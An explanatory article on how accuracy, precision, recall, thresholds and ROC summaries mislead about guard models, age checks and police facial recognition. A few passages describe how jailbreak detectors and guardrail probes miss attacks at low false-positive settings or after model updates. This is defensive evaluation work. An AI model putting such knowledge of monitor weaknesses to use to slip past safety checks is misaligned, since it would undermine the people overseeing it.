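# Why headline accuracy figures mislead about deployed safety classifiers

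## What does an accuracy figure for a safety classifier count?

A safety classifier is a model or rule that decides which cases to let through and which to flag. Chatbot operators use safety classifiers to screen prompts, shops and websites to check customers' ages, and police forces to search stored photographs for a suspect's face. Developers often summarize a classifier's quality with a single figure, accuracy, the share of test cases it decided correctly. That figure depends on the classifier, but also on the mix of test cases, the setting at which the developer ran the classifier, and what the developer counted as a correct decision.

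A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's prompts or answers. Well-known examples are Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one or more classifiers check whether a user's prompt is safe before it reaches the language model. If they judge it unsafe, the system may block it or show a warning.

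Facial age checks use software to judge someone's age from a photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software on millions of government photos. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. One gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone is above a certain age, and the other estimates their age, which the operator compares with a limit. Since estimates are often several years off, operators set that limit well above the legal one. Under a policy called Challenge-25, anyone estimated to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way, even if the legal limit is 18.

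In a face search, the system compares one photograph, the probe, with a whole database. When British police forces search the Police National Database, the software compares the probe with more than 19 million custody photos, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

### Score, threshold and decision

Most of these systems calculate a numerical score and then apply a separate rule to turn it into a decision. The rule is usually a threshold, and the system flags an input or declares a match if the score is at or above it. In an age check, the score is the person's estimated age, and the system instead flags people who fall below the threshold.

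OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, and a yes-or-no field called "flagged". OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Bangla-language models, sets out such a rule in full. The classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and the guard refuses the prompt if this is 0.43 or more. If it is lower, but no label has a probability above 0.55, the guard sends the prompt to review. It lets all other prompts pass. A second profile, for deployment, starts refusing at 0.35. The guard would therefore pass a prompt rated 0.40 unsafe and 0.58 safe under the first profile but refuse it under the second, although the classifier's scores are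 the same.

Anyone who wants a yes-or-no count has to decide whether to treat "review" cases as flagged. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe, poses the same problem. Chu and colleagues point out that someone downstream still has to decide what to do with that class.

Face searches also run with or without a threshold. In an example from Patrick Grother of NIST, a search produces eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Without a threshold, an investigator sees all eight. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first, since the second scored 2.998. The accuracy figure for any of these systems therefore depends on the threshold setting used to measure it.

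### Four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

A classifier can flag a harmful case or miss it, and it can let a harmless case through or wrongly flag it. Misses and wrongful flags are both errors, but they have different consequences. For this reason, *IREX 10*, NIST's guide to the measures in its iris-recognition tests, warns that no single number can fully describe a biometric system's accuracy. An operator can adjust the system to make one kind of error rarer, but this makes the other kind more common.

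Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from this table.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier decided correctly: (475 + 495) / 1,000 = 97%.
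- Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flagged: 475 / 500 = 95%. The remaining 5% are misses, and their share is the miss rate or false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flagged: 5 / 500 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 475 / 480 = 99.0%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 96.9%.

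Prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 50% here because the developer chose an even split. Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, so they stay the same if the developer adds more prompts of the same kinds to the other row. Precision uses both rows. The 99% depends heavily on the even split, and where harm is rare, most of the cases the same classifier flags can be harmless.

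Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. A second classifier that missed 5 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 25 harmless ones would also make 30 errors and reach 97%, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a service that thousands of people use for ordinary work, it would wrongly block five times as many requests as the first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, uses accuracy as its primary measure but also reports the false negative rate, the false positive rate and accuracy per category, so readers can tell two such classifiers apart.

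Readers can sometimes calculate an unreported rate from published results. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) gives its best prompt classifier an accuracy of 95.4%, a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 95.9% at a threshold of 0.25. Together, these figures imply that about half of the test prompts were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Another classifier in the same test had the highest precision, 96.3%, and the lowest recall, 86.0%. It raised fewer false alarms per correct flag but missed about one in seven harmful prompts.

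F1 is a common alternative to accuracy in work on guard models. When calculated for the unsafe class, it leaves out the 495 harmless prompts that the guard let through. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports three versions of F1: the score for the unsafe class alone, the unweighted mean of the scores for the safe and unsafe classes, and the unsafe-class score over several pooled sets of safe and harmful cases. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the first would be 96.9% and the second 97.0%, but they can differ widely when one class is much smaller than the other. For attack-only test sets, the paper reports only recall, since these sets contain no harmless cases that the guard could wrongly flag, and a guard that blocked every prompt would score 100% on them.

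### Accuracy as a weighted average

For any division of the test cases into groups that do not overlap,

accuracy = sum over all groups of (group's share of the test cases × accuracy within the group).

In the example, the guard classified 95% of the harmful prompts and 99% of the harmless ones correctly, so its accuracy was 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 99% = 97%. The developer chose the weights of 0.5, which do not depend on the guard. In the data that Chu and colleagues assembled from Taiwanese sources, 7.18% of the prompts are unsafe. With that mix, the same guard with the same error rates would have an accuracy of 98.7%.

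The formula also works for subgroups, meaning any part of the test cases whose errors an evaluator can count separately, such as a language, a category of harm or a demographic group. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of cases in a group that makes up 95% of the test, and on 20% of cases in a group that makes up the other 5%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, so the developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98%. In a test of 10,000 cases, the classifier would make 95 errors on the large group's 9,500 cases and 100 errors on the small group's 500. The small group would have more than half of all the errors, and each of its cases would be 20 times as likely to be misclassified. When the groups are demographic and the threshold is the same for both, this kind of gap in an error rate is called a demographic differential.

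The overall error rate would have been 1% if the test set had left out the small group, and 4.8% if the group had made up a fifth of the test. Both figures would be arithmetically correct. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, complained that aggregate metrics in general limit what outsiders can understand about a system. One reason is that nobody can recover each group's error rate from the weighted average.

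Age checks offer a measured example. NIST (2024) found that one algorithm, from the US developer ROC, wrongly passed 2.0% of 14-year-olds under a Challenge-25 policy and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. A test with equal numbers of both ages would give a combined rate of about 6%, and a test with nine 14-year-olds for every 17-year-old would give 2.8%. NIST responds to this by making the weights explicit. It calculates

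ineffectiveness = Σ wᵢ pᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ pᵢ,

where the sum runs over all ages i below the legal limit, wᵢ is the share of the population with that age, pᵢ is the likelihood that a person of that age would try to get past the check, and eᵢ is the share of them whom the algorithm wrongly passes. For its illustration NIST assumed that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. It calls this model ad hoc and expects local analysts to replace it. The assumption may well be wrong, but a reader can see it and put in another, which a plain average over whatever photos happened to be available does not allow.

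An accuracy figure may also leave out cases the classifier failed to process. Hanaoka and colleagues list a failure-to-process rate beside the age errors, and for one algorithm it reached 4.3% on photos from border crossings. Similarly, a guard model built on a language model sometimes answers the prompt instead of classifying it. If 20 of the 25 misses in the example had been prompts for which the guard gave no readable verdict, leaving them out would have raised accuracy from 97% to 99%.

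### Other quantities with the same name

So far a case has counted as correct if one yes-or-no decision was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a much stricter rule for two models that label content under a written policy. In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an input counted as correct only if the model's labels for all of them matched the reference labels. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% on this "multi-policy accuracy".

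OpenAI's 46.3% accuracy figure counts an input as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy supplied. If the model labels an input under 15 policies and gets 14 right, the input counts as an error. A score below 50% therefore does not mean that the model does worse than a coin toss on each policy. With 15 policies, 95% accuracy on each and independent errors, the expected score is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Five policies at 86% each would give 47%. OpenAI does not state how many policies it supplied, and errors under related policies are unlikely to be independent, so the 46.3% cannot be converted into an accuracy per policy.

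OpenAI reported F1 instead on two public test sets, where the same model scored 82.9% and 79.3%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model beat gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on multi-policy accuracy (46.3% against 43.2%) but scored lower on ToxicChat, one of the public sets (79.3% against 81.0%). Because both the test cases and the measure differed, the comparison does not show which caused the change in ranking.

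For age estimation, NIST defines accuracy as the share of photos for which the estimate is less than a chosen number of years from the true age. An estimate's accuracy by this definition does not determine whether the check makes the right decision at a till. With a five-year tolerance, an estimate of 24 for a 17-year-old counts as inaccurate because it is seven years off, but a Challenge-25 policy, which requires proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, correctly stops the customer. The same estimate for a 28-year-old counts as accurate because it is only four years off, but the check asks an adult for proof of age. NIST considers the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age, unsuitable for judging age verification because it does not show how many estimates are far too high.

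Some safety classifiers have no published accuracy figure. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) instead gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Developers can use them to compare models, but cannot calculate from them how many harmless messages a particular threshold would block.

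### The terms of face analysis

Public tests of face analysis use other names for the same four outcomes, and in age checks positive and negative are swapped. NIST counts a person who passes an age check as old enough as a "positive". A false positive is therefore a 16-year-old who gets through, which would be a miss for a guard model. A false negative is an adult who has to show proof of age, which would be a false alarm. At a challenge age of 25 and a legal limit of 18, the ROC algorithm had a weighted false positive rate of 3.0% and a weighted false negative rate of 9.9%. In guard-model terms, it had a recall of 97.0% for under-age customers and wrongly flagged 9.9% of adults.

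In a face search, a positive case is a search for someone who is in the database. The false negative identification rate is the share of these searches that fail to return that person. One minus this rate corresponds to recall, and NIST calls it the hit rate in its fingerprint tests. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that still return a candidate.

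| | Guard model | Facial age check | Face search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | a prompt or answer | a photo of a customer | a search |
| Case to flag | harmful content | person under the legal age | person in the database |
| Flagging means | blocking or warning | asking for proof of age | returning a candidate |
| Recall | recall | 1 − NIST's false positive rate | hit rate |
| False positive rate | false positive rate | NIST's false negative rate | false positive identification rate |

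One-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face, has a further measure. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the algorithm wrongly declares to be the same person. It too is a false positive rate, but the case is a pair of photos and not a search, and the difference is large. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the connection for algorithms that carry out a search as N separate comparisons, where N is the number of photos in the database:

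false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ,

which is roughly N × false match rate as long as the result is small. An algorithm with a false match rate of one in a million is right about 99.9999% of pairs of different people. If it searches 1,000 photos for someone who is not among them, the chance of a false candidate is 0.1%. With 100,000 photos it is 9.5%, and with 19 million, the size of the British police collection, practically every such search would return somebody. (The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration and not a measurement of the police software.) A significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some of them keep the false positive identification rate steady as the database grows. For those the formula does not apply, and only a test with actual searches can establish the rate.

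## How can a classifier with 97% accuracy be wrong about most of what it flags?

In the example of 1,000 prompts, the guard model classified 97% correctly, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. But half the prompts in that test were harmful. On a chatbot that people mostly use for homework, code and recipes, harmful requests might be closer to one in a thousand. With the same recall and false positive rate, the guard would then be wrong about ten of every eleven requests it flagged.

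### Precision by counting

Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The guard flags 95% of the harmful ones, which is 950. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 flagged requests, 950 are harmful, so precision is 8.7%.

The same count works for any number of cases N. There are N × prevalence harmful cases, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its recall. There are N × (1 − prevalence) harmless cases, and it flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the harmful flagged cases by all flagged cases cancels N and leaves:

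precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

For the guard with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Harmful requests flagged, per million | Harmless requests flagged, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
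| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Better recall hardly improves precision when harmful requests are this rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a guard that caught every harmful request would still have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 48.7%.

### Ranking classifiers by accuracy

The guard classifies 989,960 of the million requests correctly, so its accuracy in use is about 99.0%. A filter that never flags anything gets all 999,000 harmless requests right and scores 99.9%, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on real traffic would pick that filter over the guard.

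Harmful requests now make up only 0.1% of the weight in accuracy, so lowering the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points increases accuracy about as much as raising recall from zero to 100%.

On a balanced test set, the do-nothing filter scores only 50%, but the guard and the second classifier from the previous section, which has 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate, both score 97%. In a million requests, the second classifier would flag 990 harmful and 49,950 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.9%. It would catch 40 more harmful requests than the guard but raise 39,960 more false alarms, or about a thousand for each extra catch. That may be worth it if the requests concern biological weapons, but probably isn't if they contain insults. Accuracy can't be used to decide this because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

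### Why test sets contain so many harmful cases

Developers have a good reason to build test sets that are half harmful. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one harmful request, which is too few to estimate recall. A developer would have to label about half a million randomly sampled requests to collect 500 harmful ones.

Police forces have the same difficulty with live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Nobody knows how many people on the list walked past unrecognized. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British forces, says a force can measure recall only by "seeding", which means adding known people such as police staff to a special watchlist and counting how often the system spots them.

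A developer can estimate a classifier's precision in real use by combining the recall and false positive rate from a balanced test with the real prevalence of harmful cases, as long as the harmful and harmless cases in the test resemble those in real use.

A small test leaves the false positive rate uncertain, and precision in use depends heavily on that rate. The guard wrongly flagged 5 of 500 harmless prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its true false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If 0.1% of prompts in use are harmful, precision could be from about 4% to 23%. A developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%.

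### The base-rate fallacy in security alarms

The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring prevalence when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson applied this idea to software that searches a computer network's activity logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Axelsson starts with a medical test that correctly classifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

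He then imagines a small network with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, for a total of 20 suspicious records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At that same false alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% would lower the share of real alarms only to about 58%. But with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection, or about 50 false alarms for every real one.

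Axelsson assumed the numbers of intrusions and records rather than measuring them. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection rate does, which holds wherever the events to detect are rare enough. He did not expect faster computers to help, since they would produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions.

### Two error rates for the same police alerts

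For live facial recognition, the College of Policing defines the false alert rate as the number of people who trigger a false alert divided by everyone who passes the camera. Since nearly all passers-by are not on the watchlist, this is almost the same as the false positive rate. Critics often divide by the number of alerts instead, which gives the share of alerts that are wrong, or 1 − precision.

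In 2019, researchers at the University of Essex evaluated six facial recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The police called the report unbalanced and gave an error rate of 0.1%. An expert explained to Verdict that the two rates differed because the researchers had divided the wrong matches by all matches, which gives 81%, while the police had divided them by all the faces scanned.

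The Metropolitan Police's results have improved greatly since then. In 2024–25, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces and that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force considers this imbalance statistically insignificant.

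The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment that year up to 16 October. The rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts, although a few rows contain small inconsistencies. The "false alert rate" column divides false alerts by the number of faces.

Two other recent trials show how far the rates can diverge. The British Transport Police began scanning passengers at London railway stations in February 2026. By June, the system had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months and reported nine incorrect alerts. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia*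 (2026) gives the total alerts as 292.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, six early trials | not given | 42 | 34 | 0.1% | 81% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2026 to 16 October | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
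| British Transport Police, 2026 to June | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The railway trial and the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 had the same error rate per face. About 199 of every 200 Metropolitan Police alerts were right, but the railway trial produced only one alert, and it was wrong. One alert is too few to reliably estimate how often the railway system's alerts are wrong, but the trial does show that a system can have a tiny error rate per face without having found anyone.

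The Metropolitan Police figures also show that precision can be high even when targets are rare. In 2026 about one face in 1,600 led to a correct alert, which is rarer than the harmful requests in the chatbot example. Precision was still above 99%, because only about one face in 270,000 led to a false alert.

The College of Policing's guideline is far looser, advising forces to keep false alerts at or below 0.1% of passers-by in most scenarios. If the Metropolitan Police had been at that limit in 2026, the 4.65 million faces would have produced 4,650 false alerts and some 2,860 correct ones, so 62% of alerts would have been wrong. The six early trials met the same limit, yet four in five of their alerts were wrong. A limit on false alerts per passer-by restricts how many people the system disturbs, but does not ensure that officers can trust an alert.

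Laboratory results also poorly predicted the number of false alerts. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory suggested one false alert per 6,000 faces at the force's default threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. At that rate, the force would have had about 775 false alerts in 2026 instead of 17, though it now uses a somewhat higher threshold.

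Even the rate per alert depends on which alerts the police count as correct. In the 2026 list, about 50 alerts appear as true but "unconfirmed". If all of them were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to about 2.3%. A correct alert also does not always lead to an arrest. POST counts 962 arrests from the 2,067 correct alerts of 2024–25, so precision would be 46% if only arrests counted as successes.

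Neither rate includes people on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognize. A camera that never raised an alert would have a false alert rate of zero. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that in a test of the system used by Essex Police, false alerts were extremely rare, but the software recognized only about half the people on the watchlist. The College warns forces against pushing recall too high, since this may produce more false alerts than they can manage.

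### When a flag only triggers a second check

Low precision can be acceptable if a flag leads only to a quick second check. Showing proof of age at a till takes most adults a few seconds. The British Transport Police say that at railway stations, an officer compares the camera image with the person and then decides whether to speak to them. The BBC reported that the Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in 2024–25, and that officers did not stop four of the people and arrested none. A second check reduces the harm of a false alert but does not remove it. Western Australia's police commissioner said that nobody was arrested after the nine false alerts there, but that each one led to an interaction, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026).

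A second check can also be another classifier. Suppose the chatbot's operator passes all 10,940 flagged requests to a second classifier, which again catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 902 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, raising precision from 8.7% to 90% but lowering overall recall to about 90%.

This assumes that the two guards' errors are independent, which is unlikely. The harmless requests that the first guard wrongly flagged are probably those that look most like harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. If the second guard also flagged 20% of them, about 2,000 harmless requests would remain and precision would be only 31%. An operator therefore needs to measure the second guard's error rate on cases that the first has already flagged, because the rate on ordinary traffic will probably be lower.

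Human review may make fewer mistakes, but it costs more. At one minute per flag, reviewing the 10,940 flags would take 182 hours, including 167 hours on harmless requests. Reviewers would spend an average of 11.5 minutes for each harmful request they found, which is easy to justify for serious threats. But review time grows with traffic, and a service with 100 million requests a day would need more than 18,000 hours of review daily.

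Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking them seriously. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments on computer security, and content reviewers may behave differently. If they do react this way, their review will miss more harmful cases just when the classifier's operator relies on it most. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson mentions old advice among security experts that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

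*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for network operators, who find it costly to respond to every signal but make the system useless if they ignore the signals. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. A chatbot operator could similarly wait until an account had several flags before acting. That would spare most users who trigger a single false alarm, but it would not stop the first attempt by someone who needs only one harmful answer.

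## How do the results change when the threshold moves?

The two classifiers in the first section both reached 97% accuracy, but one missed more harmful prompts and the other raised more false alarms. They could be the same model at two thresholds. At a lower threshold, the model flags everything it would flag at a higher one, and usually more, so recall and the false positive rate rise and fall together.

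### A guard with normally distributed scores

Suppose a guard model's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful prompts follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of 4. The guard flags every prompt that scores at or above a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t), and recall = 1 − Φ(t − 4).

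| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy if half the prompts are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 99% | 97.0% |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 97.1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 90.9% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 61% | 80.5% |

Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 2, where the two curves cross. Raising the threshold from 1.64 to 2.33 hardly changes accuracy but removes four-fifths of the false alarms.

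Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 lowers test accuracy by six points. But on the chatbot where one request in a thousand is harmful, it would remove nine-tenths of the false alarms and raise precision from 9% to 45%. In every million requests, the classifier would miss about 130 more harmful ones. The threshold with the best test accuracy would give a precision of only 4% on this chatbot.

### ROC and detection-error-tradeoff curves

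A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. A threshold above all scores gives the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, and a threshold below all scores gives the top right corner, where it flags everything. Good classifiers have curves that pass close to the top left corner, while random scores produce a diagonal line.

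On an ordinary ROC plot, all false positive rates below 1% fall in the leftmost 1% of the width, so a reader can barely tell the thresholds 2.33 and 3.09 apart. A detection-error-tradeoff curve spreads these rates out by plotting misses against false positives on stretched axes, which are often logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the step from 1% to 10%. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses a logarithmic scale for face searches because operators need very low false positive rates.

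An operator reads such a curve by finding the false positive rate that the service can tolerate and looking up the miss rate there. For the example guard, the miss rate is 5% at a false positive rate of 1%, 18% at 0.1% and 39% at 0.01%. A lower curve is better, but the curves of two classifiers can cross. One may miss less at a false positive rate of 5% and the other at 0.1%, so the better choice depends on the false positive rate at which the operator will run the classifier.

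### What the area under the curve leaves out

Many papers summarize the ROC curve by the area under it (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for perfect separation and 0.998 for the example guard.

The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. A classifier that caught no harmful inputs at false positive rates below 1%, and all of them from 1% up, would have an area of 0.99. A second classifier with the same area, whose scores for harmful and harmless inputs followed normal curves of equal width, would catch 83% of harmful inputs at a false positive rate just below 1%, where the first catches none.

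Measured gaps can be nearly as large. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that examine a language model's internal signals for attempts to bypass its safety training. One detector had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.962 over 12 kinds of attack, but its recall averaged only 17.4% with the threshold set for 1% false positives. If the scores for attacks and harmless inputs followed normal curves of equal width, that area would give a recall of about 57%. The best of the four detectors averaged 41.6% recall at this setting.

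Small threshold changes can have large effects. For one kind of attack, recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Most of these attacks scored just below the first threshold. They still scored higher than most harmless inputs, so the area under the ROC curve was a respectable 0.942.

The area also doesn't show whether a threshold has become outdated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internal states. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of 18 cases, but the area changed by at most 0.0058 in every case. In the normal example, adding 1.3 to every score would cause a similar rise without changing the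 area, because the scores would stay in the same order.

### A group whose harmless prompts score higher

Suppose one group of the guard's users writes harmless prompts that score one unit higher on average, perhaps because their work involves drugs or weapons. The group's false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t − 1).

| Threshold | False positive rate, other users | False positive rate, this group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
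|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 26% | 21 | 5 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 | 9 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 18 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.32 | 33 |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms for everyone and narrows the gap between the group's false-alarm rate and everyone else's, but the ratio of the two rates grows because a normal curve falls proportionally faster towards its end. Between 2.33 and 3.09, the gap shrinks by almost four-fifths while the ratio doubles. A developer could truthfully report that the disparity had fallen, using the gap, or that it had risen, using the ratio. If the group wrote 5% of all harmless prompts, it would receive about a third of the false alarms at 2.33 and about half at 3.09.

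A separate threshold of 3.33 would bring the group's false positive rate down to 1%. If the group's harmful prompts still had an average score of 4, its recall would then be 75%. If they also scored one unit higher, recall would be 95%. In that case the area under the group's own ROC curve would be 0.998, the same as for everyone else, so comparing areas would not reveal the difference in false positive rates under a shared threshold. Separate thresholds are often impractical. NIST, which has measured demographic differentials in face searches, notes that a system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photo.

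### Fixing the false positive rate first

Scores from different face-recognition algorithms have no common scale. Some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns that they are not probabilities of a match. The same cutoff would therefore mean something different for each algorithm.

In its one-to-one tests, NIST fixes the false match rate instead. It runs each algorithm on many pairs of photos of different people and finds the threshold at which a chosen share of them, such as one in a million, would count as a match. It then counts how many pairs of photos of the *same* person score below that threshold. All the algorithms have the same false match rate on the test, so their misses are directly comparable. The threshold still depends on which pairs are used. NIST's instructions specify pairs of people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, who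 are harder to tell apart than random strangers, so random pairs would lead to a lower threshold.

Measuring very low false positive rates requires a lot of data. A laboratory testing face recognition can form almost 50 million pairs of different people from one photo each of 10,000 people, although pairs that share a person are not independent. Developers of guard models cannot multiply their test cases this way, and 500 harmless prompts are too few to set a threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate.

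### Default cutoffs in guard models

Evaluators usually test guard models at the developer's cutoff. As Chu and colleagues explain, a guard built on a language model begins its answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and an evaluator has to recover a score from that word's probability. A guard that chooses the more likely of two words is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. Some commercial services do not give customers a score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) names Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail as examples, and therefore reports only recall, false positive rates and F1 for the decisions that guards return.

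A cutoff of 0.5 makes sense under certain conditions. If a prompt is harmful with probability p, letting it through has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The cutoff should be 0.5 only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cutoff should be 0.1. Both cutoffs are correct only if the guard's score is the actual probability of harm.

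In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tried different cutoffs on prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest at a cutoff near 0.1, so testing these guards at 0.5 understated what they could do. But a cutoff chosen for the best F1 on one test set may produce too many false alarms in use, especially if that set contains a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic.

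In its documentation for the small guard model *HarmAug-Guard*, Mozilla.ai also gives a default threshold of 0.5, and advises developers to lower it to catch borderline content or raise it to reduce false alarms. With the default decision rule, the guard wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts in the XSTest test set and 28.8% in OR-Bench. The false alarm rate was eight times as high on OR-Bench at the same cutoff, though both sets contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

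### Are the scores probabilities?

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the decisions into bins by confidence and calculates

expected calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|).

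If a guard were 95% confident on every prompt but right on only 80%, the error would be 15%.

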